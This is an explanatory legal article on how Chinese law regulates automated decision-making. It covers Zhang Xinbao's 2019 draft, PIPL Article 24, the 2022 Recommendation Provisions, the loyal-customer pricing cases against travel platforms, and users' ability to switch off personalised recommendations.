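# Zhang Xinbao on automated decision-making and algorithmic regulation under Chinese law

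## Zhang Xinbao's draft law and the text of Article 24

Zhang Xinbao (张新宝, born 1961) is a Chinese scholar of civil law and a professor at Renmin University of China Law School in Beijing. He and Ge Xin wrote a model statute on personal information, which appeared in English in October 2019, almost two years before China had such a law. The National People's Congress Standing Committee passed the *中华人民共和国个人信息保护法* (2021), or Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), on 20 August 2021, and it took effect on 1 November. Its Article 24 governs automated decision-making, in which a computer program analyses or assesses a person's habits, interests, finances, health or credit and a decision follows. Such decisions can include quoting a regular customer a higher price in an online shop, choosing the next clip in a video feed, or refusing a loan.

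Zhang came to the subject from tort law, the part of civil law that deals with compensation for harm. He joined the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in 1986, studied American tort law at Syracuse University from 1991 to 1993, took his doctorate at the Academy in 1997 and moved to Renmin in 2002. His books run along the same line. The library record VIAF's *Zhang, Xinbao* lists works on the legal protection of privacy and of reputation, on torts committed over the internet, and on personal information protection law. (It also lists a history of the Opium War that is almost certainly a namesake's, so it is a rough guide and no more.)

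In 2019 Zhang also published a journal article on the personal information clause in the General Provisions of the Civil Law, the 2017 statute that became the opening book of China's Civil Code. Zhou Hanhua, of the Academy's law institute, cites that article in *个人信息保护的法律定位* (2020), where he argues that personal information protection fits poorly in civil law. Zhou thinks a person's control over their information is a new right under public law, and that lawyers get confused when they treat it as closely related to privacy.

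### The 2019 draft

Zhang and Ge (2019) wrote *Personal Information Protection Law (Expert Suggestion Draft)*, which has nine chapters and 106 articles, as a reference for lawmakers. The draft came from a National Social Science Fund project on internet security legislation, for which Zhang was the lead expert. In the foreword, they summarize their approach as "strengthening two pillars, balancing three sides". The pillars are stronger protection for sensitive personal information and fuller use of ordinary personal information. The sides are the people the information describes, the companies that process it ("information businesses" in the draft) and the state.

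Article 34 of the draft gives a fair idea of what this vague slogan means in practice. A company that wants to use information beyond its original purpose must normally notify people and get their consent. But if the new purpose does not significantly increase the effect on their rights, and the company offers an easy way to refuse, anyone who does nothing counts as having agreed. This rule does not apply to sensitive information, and the PIPL has no equivalent. Under the PIPL's Article 14, a handler (the organisation or person that decides why and how to process personal information) who relies on consent must ask again whenever the purpose changes. On this point, at least, Zhang and Ge were friendlier to business than the legislature was.

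Automated decisions make the two pillars somewhat harder to apply. Software can infer a person's health or finances from ordinary records, such as a list of purchases, so a rule based on the sensitivity of the collected information may not account for sensitive facts that a company infers from it.

The draft treats the state, the third side, as both a regulator and a user of data. Companies and government departments get a chapter each. The company chapter includes Article 39, on automated decisions about credit, insurance and jobs, and Article 53, on targeted marketing. None of the draft's 106 headings concerns prices. The government chapter has no heading on automated decisions, although departments share the duty in Article 27 to assess risks beforehand. The PIPL is broader on this point because its Article 33 applies the whole law to state organs, with some special rules. Article 24 therefore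 covers automated decisions by government offices as well as by lenders.

Although Zhang is a tort scholar, the draft relies heavily on regulators. Zhang and Ge specify administrative penalties for each violation but leave civil and criminal liability to general clauses. The PIPL goes further on civil liability. Under Article 69, a handler whose processing causes harm must pay damages unless it can prove it was not at fault.

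Searches of open sources turn up the 2019 draft, but not the text of Zhang's journal articles, any interviews, or the article-by-article commentary on the PIPL that he reportedly published in 2021. The draft is good evidence of what he wanted in 2019 from a future law, but it doesn't show how he reads Article 24.

### Article 24, paragraph by paragraph

The first paragraph applies whenever a handler uses personal information for automated decision-making. The handler must ensure that the decision-making is transparent and that the result is fair and impartial. It must not impose "unreasonable differential treatment" on individuals in prices or other transaction terms. The PIPL does not define "unreasonable".

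The second paragraph covers information and marketing that a handler pushes to individuals by automated means. The handler must either provide an option that does not target the person's characteristics, alongside the personalised version, or give the person a convenient way to refuse. Because the text says "or", the handler can choose which to provide.

The third paragraph allows a person to require the handler to explain a decision that has a major effect on their rights and interests, and to refuse to let the handler make such a decision by automated means alone. The legislature gave no examples of these decisions, whereas Zhang and Ge named credit, insurance and employment.

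All three paragraphs depend on the definition in Article 73. Automated decision-making there means the activity of using a computer program to analyse or assess, automatically, a person's "behavioural habits, interests and hobbies, or economic, health or credit status, etc.", and making a decision. The list is open-ended because of the "etc.", but the definition still has two parts, and an activity must satisfy both:

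- There must be an assessment of a person. A shop whose software discounts every hundredth order decides automatically, but it has assessed nobody.
- There must be a decision. A company that compiles a profile and never acts on it is outside Article 24, though the rest of the PIPL still covers the profile.

The word "solely" (仅) is absent from the definition and appears only in the third paragraph, in the right to refuse. On a natural reading, the duties of transparency and fairness therefore still apply when an employee briefly checks the output before it goes out. The right to refuse is narrower, and a handler that puts a human into the process can argue that the right no longer applies.

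### How the wording changed

Official drafting was already under way when the Zhang–Ge draft appeared. In October 2020, Liu Junchen, a deputy head of the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission, told the National People's Congress Standing Committee that the Commission had started work in 2018 with the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. He said the drafters had commissioned expert groups to study particular topics, but he did not name the experts. The later committee reports that the Standing Committee published with the law do not mention Zhang or Ge.

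Similar wording would not prove influence either. Zhang and Ge describe automated analysis as covering work performance, finances, health and hobbies, which is close to the list in Article 73. But both lists also resemble the definition of "profiling" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and Liu said that the drafters had drawn on foreign and international rules, including the EU's. Two texts with a common model would look alike whether or not one drew on the other. Zhang's draft may have shaped Article 24, but nothing in the public record supports that claim.

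The record shows when each part of Article 24 was added. In the first official draft, *中华人民共和国个人信息保护法(草案)* of October 2020, the rule was Article 25 and had two paragraphs. The second draft followed in April 2021. DigiChina, a Stanford-hosted project on Chinese technology policy, published it in English as *Translation* (2021).

| | First draft, October 2020 | Second draft, April 2021 | Final law, August 2021 |
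|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Article 25, two paragraphs | Article 25, three paragraphs | Article 24, three paragraphs |
| Standard for the result | Fair and reasonable | Fair and reasonable | Fair and impartial |
| Prices and other terms | No rule | No rule | No unreasonable differential treatment |
| Marketing and pushed information | An untargeted option | An untargeted option or a way to refuse | An untargeted option or a convenient way to refuse |
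| Who may demand an explanation | Anyone who believes the decision has a major effect on them | Anyone facing a decision that has a major effect on them | As in the second draft |

Two of the April changes favoured handlers. The first draft required them to offer an untargeted option in marketing, but from the second draft on they could offer a way to refuse instead. The first draft also allowed an individual to seek an explanation if he or she "believes" (认为) an automated decision has a major effect on his or her interests. The second draft removed that word, so the effect itself has to be major, and a handler can dispute whether it is. This matters to someone who wants to know why a lender's software rejected them, for example. The legislature's Constitution and Law Committee reported the marketing change to the Standing Committee in April 2021, but gave no separate reason for changing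 the test for an explanation.

The price clause was added last. On 17 August 2021 the same committee reported that some Standing Committee members, localities, government departments and members of the public wanted specific rules against several abuses. One was 大数据杀熟 (literally "big data killing the familiar"), the use of customer data to charge loyal or frequent customers more for the same thing. In response, the committee proposed the ban on unreasonable differential treatment, and the law passed three days later.

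Duan, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *聚光灯下的新篇章*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, counted the clause among the core revisions and wrote that the final text explicitly names "big data killing the familiar". The phrase appears in the committee's report, not in Article 24. This matters somewhat in practice because the enacted wording protects any individual, whether a loyal customer or a new one.

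### The Recommendation Provisions

A second set of rules, the Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Recommendation Provisions), has been in force since 1 March 2022, four months after the PIPL took effect. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator for personal information and recommendation algorithms, issued them on 31 December 2021 jointly with the market regulator, the Ministry of Public Security, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

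An earlier draft named only the CAC as an authority, according to *Translation*, an annotated English version by Creemers and Webster (2022). Webster points out that the final text also dropped an express ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags". A user tag is a label, such as an interest or a spending level, that a platform attaches to a user and uses to choose what that user sees.

The Provisions cover internet information services that use algorithms to provide information to users, and Article 2 lists five kinds:

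- generative or synthetic algorithms, which produce content;
- personalised recommendation, as in a video or shopping feed;
- ranking and selection, as in a list of trending topics;
- search filtering;
- dispatching and decision-making, for example the assignment of orders to delivery riders.

This list also ends in "etc." The overlap with Article 24 is large but incomplete. A trending list that is identical for everyone falls under the Provisions, though it does not assess any individual. A bank's internal scoring model may well fall under Article 24 but not the Provisions, because it assesses individuals and contributes to a decision about them but is hard to describe as a service that provides information to users.

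Providers of services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" must also file their algorithms with the authorities. The Provisions do not define either term, but they roughly mean services where public opinion can form or through which people can organise. Within ten working days of starting the service, the provider must submit its name, the form of service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the content it intends to make public. If the papers are complete, the CAC or its provincial counterpart has thirty working days to issue a filing number and publish the entry. The provider must then display the number on its website or app with a link to the published information. If the filed information changes, the provider must update it within ten working days.

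The filing period starts only once the service is running, so the filing is a registration, not a licence. The Provisions do not list source code among the items to submit, and the public sees a description written by the provider.

The Provisions are a departmental rule. In China's legal hierarchy, the constitution ranks highest, followed by statutes such as the PIPL, the administrative regulations of the State Council (the central government), and then departmental rules, which individual ministries and agencies issue. Article 1 names the PIPL as one of the legal bases for the Provisions, and under Article 2 the Provisions give way wherever a law or administrative regulation has a different rule.

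The ranking affects penalties. The highest fine in the Provisions is 100,000 yuan, and under Article 31 regulators apply the Provisions' own penalties only where no law or administrative regulation sets one. The PIPL does set penalties, up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover in serious cases. A platform that offers users neither an untargeted feed nor a way to switch off personalisation can break both Article 17 of the Provisions and Article 24 of the PIPL, in which case the PIPL's penalties apply.

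## Charging existing customers more

In January 2024, the Chongqing newspaper 重庆晚报 published a test of whether a travel app charged loyal customers more. *黄金会员比普通会员贵211元 APP订酒店遭遇大数据杀熟* (2024), which credits the national newspaper Legal Daily, describes how a reporter used two accounts to look up the same room type at a Sanya resort hotel at the same time. With no coupon used on either account, the gold member's price was 2,910 yuan a night, 211 yuan (about 8%) more than the ordinary member's price of 2,699 yuan.

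The reporter phoned customer service, and the representative first said that the platform gives newly registered users a discount. But the price breakdown showed only a total, with no discount itemised. When the reporter asked further, the representative said that the breakdown lists any extra coupons, and that otherwise the app displays a final price according to membership level. New-user discounts are ordinary marketing, but a price that depends on membership level could mean that gold members pay more because they are gold members.

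Whether charging existing customers more breaks Article 24 depends on whether the platform used personal information, whether the decision was automated, whether the terms differed and whether the difference was unreasonable.

The platform's own explanations nearly establish that it used personal information to set the price. The price apparently depended on either registration date or membership level, and both belong to an identifiable account holder. Another example in the same article is harder to classify. Two phones showed prices 5 to 10 yuan apart for a flight from Hangzhou to Kunming, and the platform said it had given out a "surprise" discount at random. If so, the discount did not depend on who the customer was and Article 24 does not apply, but a customer who sees only one price can't tell a random discount from a targeted one.

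The hotel price was clearly automatic in the everyday sense, since nobody set it individually for this guest. The legal definition also requires an assessment of the person. A membership level that summarizes past bookings fits that requirement fairly well. Checking only whether an account is new is a closer call, and a platform could argue that this doesn't assess the person at all.

The prices differed, but the platform might reply that the two offers had different cancellation terms or that the price changed between the two searches. The newspaper reported only one comparison and did not rule out either explanation.

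### When a difference is unreasonable

Most of the legal disagreement is about the word "unreasonable". One reading in the Chinese literature looks at size: a difference is unreasonable only if it goes well beyond what a sensible person would expect, or if it demeans the customer. On that reading, 8% on a hotel room would probably pass. Wen Shiyang and Zhu Haoyu (2024), of Wuhan University, reject it in *从消费者权到个人信息保护*. Most of the gaps that customers discover are only a few yuan, they argue, so a size test would leave the clause with very little to do. They look at the reason for the difference instead, and accept several:

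- changes in supply and demand, such as a higher taxi fare at a busy time;
- lower prices for vulnerable groups or particular occupations;
- different payment terms, such as cash or instalments;
- promotions, including a lower price for new users for a reasonable period.

Xie, Duan and colleagues (2021), lawyers at Han Kun, take a similar view of promotions, writing in *应对多层次的"大数据杀熟"规制体系* that Article 24 does not forbid cheaper offers to new or inactive customers. Wen and Zhu are stricter about prices that an algorithm sets by estimating what a particular customer is willing to pay. They consider any resulting price difference unreasonable, however small.

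The two practices are more alike than they seem, because a new-user discount also relies on account data and leaves existing customers paying more. In *算法个性化定价规制的逻辑转换*, Wang Xiaoye (2026), a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, says people accept student and pensioner fares because they know who gets the discount and why. Her explanation helps separate the two practices, since customers can know the same about a published new-user offer but not about a price based on a private guess about their budget.

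So the age of the cheaper account matters a lot in the hotel case. The newspaper describes it as an ordinary member's account but doesn't say when the reporter opened it. The new-user explanation is a decent defence for the platform if the account was a week old, but it fails if the account was three years old.

The gold member cannot see that account's registration date. She also cannot see which price is the normal one (2,910 yuan less a discount, or 2,699 plus a mark-up), which data were used to set her price, or what other gold members would pay. The platform should have much of this on file. As Xie and colleagues note, Article 55 of the PIPL requires handlers to assess the impact of automated decision-making in advance and keep a record. But a customer who wants an explanation under Article 24 must first show that the decision had a major effect on her, which is a heavy burden when the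 price difference is 211 yuan.

Courts may also struggle with the test, which Zhu Xiaofeng and Lin Ruiyao (2024), in *论自动化决策中交易条件合理差别待遇的认定*, find too abstract to apply as it stands. They propose weighing the interests on each side when data goes in, when the program processes it and when the result comes out. For the hotel, a court would first consider whether the platform should have used booking history at all, and then consider the 211 yuan.

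### Zhang's draft and prices

Open sources contain no statement by Zhang on the fairness duty or the price clause. His 2019 draft with Ge Xin has no pricing rule. The closest provision is Article 103, which defines sensitive information, a category of data that gets extra protection, partly by the risk that its leak or abuse will have discriminatory consequences.

Article 39 of the draft might help the gold member more. It requires a company to explain its processing and obtain consent before it uses automated analysis to decide on credit, insurance, jobs "and other such matters" that affect a person's rights. If a court counted a room price among those matters, the platform would have needed her consent. But a platform that had her consent could charge what it liked. The draft sets heavy fines for infringing people's rights over their data, at 1% to 5% of the previous year's turnover, but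 it imposes no duty to price fairly.

### Article 21 and the 2026 rules

Article 21 of the Recommendation Provisions contains nearly the same ban as Article 24, but it covers only recommendation services that sell to consumers. In the English version by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), it bars unreasonable differences based on "consumers' tendencies, trading habits and other such characteristics", a description that fits the data the hotel platform likely uses. Article 21 has no fine of its own. Article 32 requires regulators to handle violations under other laws and rules, so any penalty for violating Article 21 will probably come from the PIPL or consumer law.

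Two newer sets of rules take a different approach. The first, *网络交易平台规则监督管理办法* (2025), covers the rules that trading platforms write for their users. The market regulator and the CAC issued it in an order dated 18 December 2025, announced it on 7 January 2026, and put it into effect on 1 February. The second covers platform pricing. The same two agencies issued it with the National Development and Reform Commission, and it took effect on 10 April 2026 for five years, according to Allen & Gledhill's *China's new internet platform pricing rules* (2026).

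Wang summarises both sets of rules as forbidding different prices for the same product under equal trading conditions when consumers do not know about it. The State Council had already adopted this standard in its consumer protection regulations of March 2024, two months after the newspaper published the hotel test. Sixth Tone's *China Targets the Algorithms That Made Loyal Shoppers Pay More* (2026) describes the January announcement too broadly, as a ban on using data profiling to offer different users different prices.

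| | Article 24 | Article 21 | 2026 platform rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Any handler that uses personal information for automated decisions | Recommendation services that sell to consumers | Platforms and the merchants on them |
| Basis of the difference | Any personal information | Preferences, trading habits and similar traits | Willingness or ability to pay, preferences, habits and similar information |
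| When a difference is unlawful | It is unreasonable | It is unreasonable | Consumers do not know, and the product and trading conditions are the same |

The hotel case would be easier under the 2026 rules. The breakdown gave only a total, so the gold member could not have known that her price depended on her account. The platform's best reply would be that a new user and a gold member do not trade under equal conditions. But Jiao Haitao (2025), of China University of Political Science and Law, points out in *算法个性化定价的反垄断法立场与分析路径* that under a 2023 antitrust regulation on dominant firms, differences in customers' transaction data, preferences and habits do not put them in different conditions. Reading the platform rules the other way would be odd, because the platform could then justify a price by pointing to the same customer profile it had used to set it.

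Platforms may hide the price difference in coupons. Guo Ru, a product manager at a large internet company, told Sixth Tone that she expects platforms to list the same price for everyone but give new users large coupons and existing users small ones. Jiao regards personalised discounts as a form of personalised pricing because the net price is what matters. Article 24 also covers transaction terms other than price, so platforms cannot avoid it by using coupons.

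### Suing the platform

The best-known customer to win such a case had an invoice as evidence, which is stronger than two screenshots. In July 2020 a woman surnamed Hu, a long-standing, high-tier member of Trip.com Group's Chinese travel platform, Ctrip, used it to book a lake-view room at a Hilton hotel for nearly 2,900 yuan. When she checked out, Sixth Tone reports, her invoice showed a room price of just under 1,400 yuan. In 2021 a court in Zhejiang ordered the company to pay her nearly 4,800 yuan in total, including a refund of the difference.

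Xie and colleagues describe what is almost certainly the same judgment, by the Keqiao district court in Shaoxing, without naming the company. The court held that the company committed consumer fraud by improperly collecting and using customer data, and it awarded triple damages. The amounts are consistent with this, since three times the difference of roughly 1,500 yuan is about 4,500. The PIPL was not yet in force, so the case did not test Article 24.

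The company appealed. Wen and Zhu cite a 2021 judgment of the Shaoxing Intermediate Court, again without naming the parties, as an example of a court finding fraud because a price was "far above the market price" (远高于市场价格). The court, the year and the subject all match, so this is probably the appeal. If it is, the court upheld Hu's win on a ground that has little to do with profiling. Sixth Tone says her case is often cited as China's first judicial recognition of data-driven price discrimination, but this seems to overstate the ruling. The comparison that helped her was between the platform's price and the price on her invoice, not between her price and another customer's. The gold member would probably lose on this ground, because an 8% gap between two members hardly shows that a price is far above the market price.

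Since November 2021 a customer can also sue under Article 69 of the PIPL, which presumes that the handler was at fault, so she need not show that the platform meant to overcharge her or was careless with its software. The platform also shouldn't be able to avoid liability by blaming the algorithm. Wang Yegang (2022), in *个人信息处理者算法自动化决策致害的民事责任*, argues that handlers are responsible for the harm because they choose to use algorithms and control the results.

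But the presumption covers only fault. The customer must still prove that the platform processed her information unlawfully, that she suffered harm and that the processing caused it. Wen and Zhu consider the unlawful act and the harm difficult to prove. A customer can prove a price difference with two screenshots, but they don't show that profiling caused it.

In an earlier case from Changsha, the court found that a customer had insufficient evidence of data-based pricing. The platform had shown that its delivery fees changed over time, and the court concluded that orders placed at different times were not comparable. Wen and Zhu find this unconvincing because the platform never had to explain why the fee had changed. They propose that once a customer proves that the platform collected her data and treated her differently, the platform should have to prove that the difference was reasonable.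 Their proposal makes sense because the platform holds the pricing records, but the presumption of fault in Article 69 does not go that far.

Someone who searched but never booked has no overpayment to recover, though Wen and Zhu say that person can demand deletion of their data. A gold member who booked could claim 211 yuan, but that figure is uncertain because the ordinary member may also have paid an inflated, if lower, price. Article 69 lets a court measure damages by the customer's loss or the handler's gain, but neither is likely to make suing over one hotel night worthwhile. Wen and Zhu recommend considering a contract claim first because it requires proving fewer elements. They argue that a customer who clicks through a general data agreement has not authorised the platform to use her data to overcharge her.

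### The antitrust case against Ctrip

A regulator can demand records that a customer will never see. In January 2026 the State Administration for Market Regulation opened an antitrust investigation into Trip.com Group. Wang, writing before the decision, understood the investigation to involve both price discrimination against existing customers and interference with hotels' prices.

The reported findings concern only how Trip.com, Ctrip's operator, treated hotels. On 25 July 2026 the regulator fined the company 3.521 billion yuan, confiscated 1.658 billion yuan in illegal gains and ordered it to return 122 million yuan it had deducted from hotels, according to Xinhua's *Chinese regulator fines Ctrip operator for monopoly abuses* (2026). The regulator found that Trip.com had abused its dominance in online hotel booking by requiring certain hotels to work with it exclusively and to offer it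 the lowest price on the internet. The company said it accepted the decision and would change its practices, according to Global Times' *China's top market regulator fines Trip.com 5.179b yuan for abusing its dominance* (2026). These practices may well have raised prices for travellers in general, but the case did not settle whether Ctrip may charge a gold member more than a new one.

### Should personalised prices be allowed at all?

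Economists have long been less hostile to unequal prices than the public. Jiao explains why with an example of five customers who would pay at most 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 yuan for the same product. At a single price of 8 yuan, the first two pay less than their maximum, the third may or may not buy, and the last two don't buy. If the seller can charge each customer half a yuan less than their maximum, all five buy.

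If the third customer buys at 8 yuan, personalised pricing raises the seller's revenue from 24 to 37.5 yuan. The customers' combined gain, meaning the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay, falls from 3 yuan to 2.5. The two who would have paid most lose the most, but two people who could not afford the product before can now buy it. With other numbers, customers as a group could gain overall.

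Jiao concludes that antitrust authorities should examine the market and the overall effect of personalised pricing case by case rather than ban it outright. They should step in when a dominant firm exploits customers or shuts out rivals. China's Supreme People's Court took a similarly narrow view of antitrust law in November 2024, in a case that a passenger surnamed Li brought against the ride-hailing company Didi. Li could not prove that Didi was dominant or that the difference in treatment was substantial, but the court said that consumer or e-commerce law might still offer a remedy.

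Wang starts from the customer's right to a fair deal. She thinks a hidden personalised price is illegitimate even if it increases total welfare, because nobody can check who gains from it. The economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra estimated that over 60% of customers would pay less under personalised pricing, but Wang dismisses this as the product of a model. That is a little unfair, since they had run a pricing experiment with real customers of ZipRecruiter, an American recruitment site. Her point about checking is much stronger, because a customer who hears that most people benefit still doesn't know whether she is one of them.

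The two scholars agree on more than this suggests. Jiao's caution is about antitrust law, and he wants other laws to guarantee disclosure and a way to opt out. Both describe similar levels of disclosure: telling customers that a price is personalised, explaining the main factors behind it, and letting them see what others pay. They disagree about whether lower prices for some customers can justify a price that the others don't understand.

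Jiao's approach is hard to apply to the hotel case. It requires knowing whether the lower price attracted guests who would otherwise have stayed away, and whether gold members could easily book elsewhere. Only the platform has most of that data. Competition may also protect loyal customers less than Jiao hopes. Liu Junhai, a law professor at Renmin quoted in 重庆晚报, says that loyal customers trust the platform and stop comparing prices. Even if the overall effect were good, the gold member would still be 211 yuan worse off.

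But Jiao's worry about blanket bans has some support. Researchers writing for HKU Business School in *算法孿生* warn that forcing companies to charge everyone the same price can encourage tacit collusion, in which pricing algorithms keep prices high without the firms agreeing to it. A platform that had to treat both members equally might also charge them both 2,910 yuan.

Wang's approach needs far less evidence. The reporter could establish with two accounts and a call to customer service that the total depended on the account and that the app gave no sign of this. The weakness is that the platform could fix the problem by adding a line that reads "new-user discount: 211 yuan". The gold member would then know to look elsewhere, but if she stayed she would still pay 2,910 yuan. The added line might make the price lawful under the 2026 rules, but not under Article 24, because the ban on unreasonable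 differences also applies to prices that a platform has openly explained.

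## Turning off personalised recommendations and marketing

In June 2026 the newspaper 光明日报 (Guangming Daily) opened *个人信息保护向精细化治理深化*, an article on data protection, with a common complaint. A user who had just searched for a pair of shoes on a shopping platform went to a social media site, which recommended all kinds of shoes. The user wondered how the site knew about the search.

Someone had probably passed the information on. Xiong Jie (2022), an IT professional, describes the trade in user data in *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, which the American think tank CSIS translated. Mobile operators, phone makers and platforms such as Alibaba and Tencent share data about users with other apps through software development kits (SDKs), ready-made components that developers build into an app. He writes that a company typically holds thousands or tens of thousands of data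 points on an ordinary user, and gets more of them from other platforms than from its own business.

Suppose this user wants both the shoe advertisements and the matching feed to stop. She could refuse the messages, refuse personalisation, or have her profile deleted, but none of these replaces the others. If she blocks one shoe shop, the site can still use her interest in shoes to show her another shop's advertisement. If she turns off personalisation, the site may keep the record of her search. If the site deletes her profile but continues personalising, it starts a new profile with her next click.

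### What the texts give her

Article 53 of the Zhang–Ge draft covers marketing that a company selects for a person using her browsing history, interests, purchases or habits. The company would have to provide a clearly marked way to unsubscribe with one click. Once she unsubscribed, it would have to stop sending her this marketing, and it would have to offer her a way to delete or anonymise the information it had used for it.

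Zhang and Ge seem to have modelled this article on rules against junk mail. Just before it, they regulate marketing by phone, text message and email, with one-click unsubscribing for texts and emails and a national register of numbers that marketers may not contact. They are stricter about email than about targeted advertising, since marketers need the recipient's consent or request before sending an email but can show targeted advertisements until the user objects.

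Rules for email fit social media feeds poorly. An email has one sender, but an advertisement in a feed involves a shop that pays for it, a site that displays it and often a broker between them. Article 53 doesn't make clear which of them counts as the sender. If it is the shop, the user must unsubscribe from every shoe seller separately. If it is the site, one click might end all targeted advertising there. Either way, Article 53 doesn't cover the feed's other personalised recommendations, because a stranger's video about running shoes isn't necessarily marketing.

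The second paragraph of Article 24 covers both parts of her complaint, since it applies to pushed information as well as marketing. But the site decides whether to offer her an untargeted option or a convenient way to refuse. With the untargeted option, she may see as many advertisements as before. Some may still be for shoes, because shoes are popular or because she is reading an article about running.

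It is unclear what a user would be refusing under the PIPL's "way to refuse". Prighter's *Chapter II (Art. 13 - 37)*, an English text of this part of the law, has "a convenient way for individuals to reject" without saying what they reject, and the Chinese verb has no object either. The refusal could cover one advertisement, all advertisements or personalisation itself. A site might argue that a small cross in the corner of each advertisement is enough, but that reading would make the provision nearly useless, because the user would have to keep closing advertisements one by one.

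Article 24 of the PIPL does not cover deletion. A user who wants her personal information deleted would need to rely on Article 47, which requires handlers to delete it in certain cases, such as when she withdraws consent.

Article 17 of the Recommendation Provisions similarly lets platforms choose between offering an option that ignores individual characteristics and offering a convenient off switch. If a user switches algorithmic recommendation off, the provider must stop it immediately. Read literally, this would leave the user with very little to see, because "algorithmic recommendation" in the Provisions includes ranking and search filtering. The apps that Xiong tried treat the switch as turning off personalisation, which is surely the sensible reading.

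Article 17 also requires providers to let users choose or delete the tags used to target them. The shopper could delete the "shoes" tag without changing the rest of her feed.

The 2022 rules come closest to Zhang's proposal on turning off personalised recommendations and marketing. Both let users stop the personalisation and give them some control over the stored profile. There is no evidence that one led to the other, and part of the scheme predates both. Article 18 of the E-Commerce Law, in force since January 2019, already required online sellers to offer search results that are not based on the customer's characteristics.

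Zhang and Ge would also have let the shopper delete more than tags. Software infers tags from other data. In Xiong's example, a platform labels a user as having "considerable buying power" based on a phone model and a shopping list. If the shopper deletes the tag "shoes" but the site keeps the record of her search, the software can produce the tag again. Article 53 covers the information that the company used for marketing, which should include the search.

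Helen Toner, then at Georgetown University, wrote in DigiChina's *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021) that explicit tags are only a small part of how the short-video app Douyin picks videos, and that the videos someone watches and the time spent on each matter at least as much. She doubted that Douyin could display such data concisely even if it wanted to. Users who download their data from its sister app, TikTok, get a spreadsheet with thousands of rows of video IDs and watch times.

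Toner was commenting on a draft that would also have let users edit their tags. The final version, as translated by Toner and colleagues, mentions only choosing and deleting them.

The State Council's *Regulation on Network Data Security Management* (English version in Sabio, 2024), which took effect on 1 January 2025, gives shoppers more than either Article 24 or Article 17. Its Article 42 requires platforms that push information by automated means to provide an option to turn off personalised recommendations that is easy to understand, find and use. They must also let users refuse pushed information and delete user tags. Platforms can no longer choose just one of these measures. The regulation also outranks the Recommendation Provisions because it is an administrative regulation.

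| | Refusing the message | Refusing personalisation | Deleting the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang–Ge draft, Article 53 | One click, then the sender must stop | For marketing only | The data used for marketing, by deletion or anonymisation |
| Article 24, second paragraph | Perhaps, if the platform offers refusal | An untargeted option or a way to refuse | No rule |
| Recommendation Provisions, Article 17 | No separate rule | An untargeted option or an off switch | User tags |
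| Network data regulation, Article 42 | A way to refuse pushed information | An off option | User tags |

Even under the strongest of these rules, she has to find the setting in both apps, because turning off personalisation on the social media site doesn't stop the shopping platform from passing on her next search.

### Finding the switch

Xiong looked for the option to turn off personalised recommendations around 1 March 2022, when the Recommendation Provisions took effect. Many common apps had one in their settings by then, but he still needed a fair amount of time to find it in several of the big ones, although he works in IT and knew what he was looking for. He remarks that a function is no use if most users can't find it.

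He then turned off personalisation on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, and kept a rough count of what its "Select" page showed him. No more than three new items appeared each day. Answers from many days earlier kept reappearing, and several times the first page contained the same item twice. Zhihu also has a "Hot List" of its most visited questions, which needs no personal data, but nothing from it appeared on the page. Xiong suspected that Zhihu was deliberately slowing the page's updates to make users turn personalisation back on.

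This was one person's count on one app, more than four years ago, and Zhihu may have built its untargeted feed in a hurry. But haste makes the missing Hot List hard to explain, since the company already had popular material it could have shown to everyone. Either way, Zhihu may not have broken any rule, because Article 17 requires a provider to stop targeting but sets no standard for what the user sees afterwards.

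Published tests of whether the switch resets itself, for example after an update or a new login, are hard to find. None of the Chinese texts sets how long a refusal lasts. A switch that turned itself back on without notice would still be hard to reconcile with Article 17, because the provider would be resuming a service the user had chosen to end.

The right of refusal in Zhang and Ge's draft may also not cover people who browse without logging in. Article 13 lists it among the general rights, but it applies only to personal information, meaning information that can identify someone, alone or combined with other data. Ding Xiaodong, a colleague of Zhang's at Renmin, argues in *用户画像、个性化推荐与个人信息保护* that records of anonymous browsing should count as personal information, so that these users too have a right to know about profiling and to refuse it.

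### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

In August 2026 the CAC reported on a joint campaign with the industry and public security ministries, in a statement carried by 新华网's *2026年个人信息保护系列专项行动取得阶段性成效* (2026). The regulators had examined products from more than 1,000 companies and institutions and required corrections. The problems they checked for included apps that offer no way to turn off personalised advertising and privacy rules that don't make clear that a company collects data for advertising or profiling. The CAC did not report how many of these companies and institutions offered no way to turn off personalised advertising.

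Across the whole campaign, regulators checked over 20,000 apps and SDKs, made more than 4,000 of them correct something, publicly named more than 1,100 and removed or otherwise penalised more than 400. By August they had matched the number named in all of 2025, which was also more than 1,100 according to the CAC's annual report as summarised in 新华网's *违规收集使用个人信息 去年超千款App等被通报* (2026). But these totals cover every kind of data fault, so they can't show whether the off switch has become more common or works any better.

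The individual notices suggest that inspectors spend much of their time on more basic failings. In September 2026 the CAC named 30 apps, and 中国新闻网's *中央网信办通报30款App个人信息收集使用问题* (2026) lists what was wrong with them:

- 11 had no working way to close an account;
- 9 gave an incomplete or inaccurate account of the data they collected;
- 6 published no rules on data collection at all;
- 4 forced or pestered users to grant permissions that the app didn't need.

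The list does not include missing personalisation switches. The largest group still matters to the shopper, because closing her account is her last option if every other setting fails. The operators had 15 working days to fix the problems and report back.

A month earlier, the industry ministry had named 26 apps and SDKs after spot checks by outside testers. The headline fault in 法治网's *信息窗口无法关闭、违规收集个人信息……26款App及SDK被通报* (2026) was information windows that users could not close, which denied them the most basic way to refuse a message.

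### How many people want to opt out?

Xu Ke and Cheng Hua (2022), a lawyer and an economist, report a survey in *算法悖论与制度因应*. In December 2021 they sent 15 million questionnaires through the survey platform Wenjuanxing and the payment app Alipay. They got 6,941 valid replies, about one for every 2,200 sent, and 67% of the respondents were men.

More than 60% of respondents thought that personalised recommendations invaded their privacy, but 28.99% wanted to turn off product recommendations based on traits such as sex, tastes, location and browsing records. Only 7.17% preferred advertisements that are the same for everyone. Yet over 45% said they usually turn off personalised recommendations to avoid harm from algorithms.

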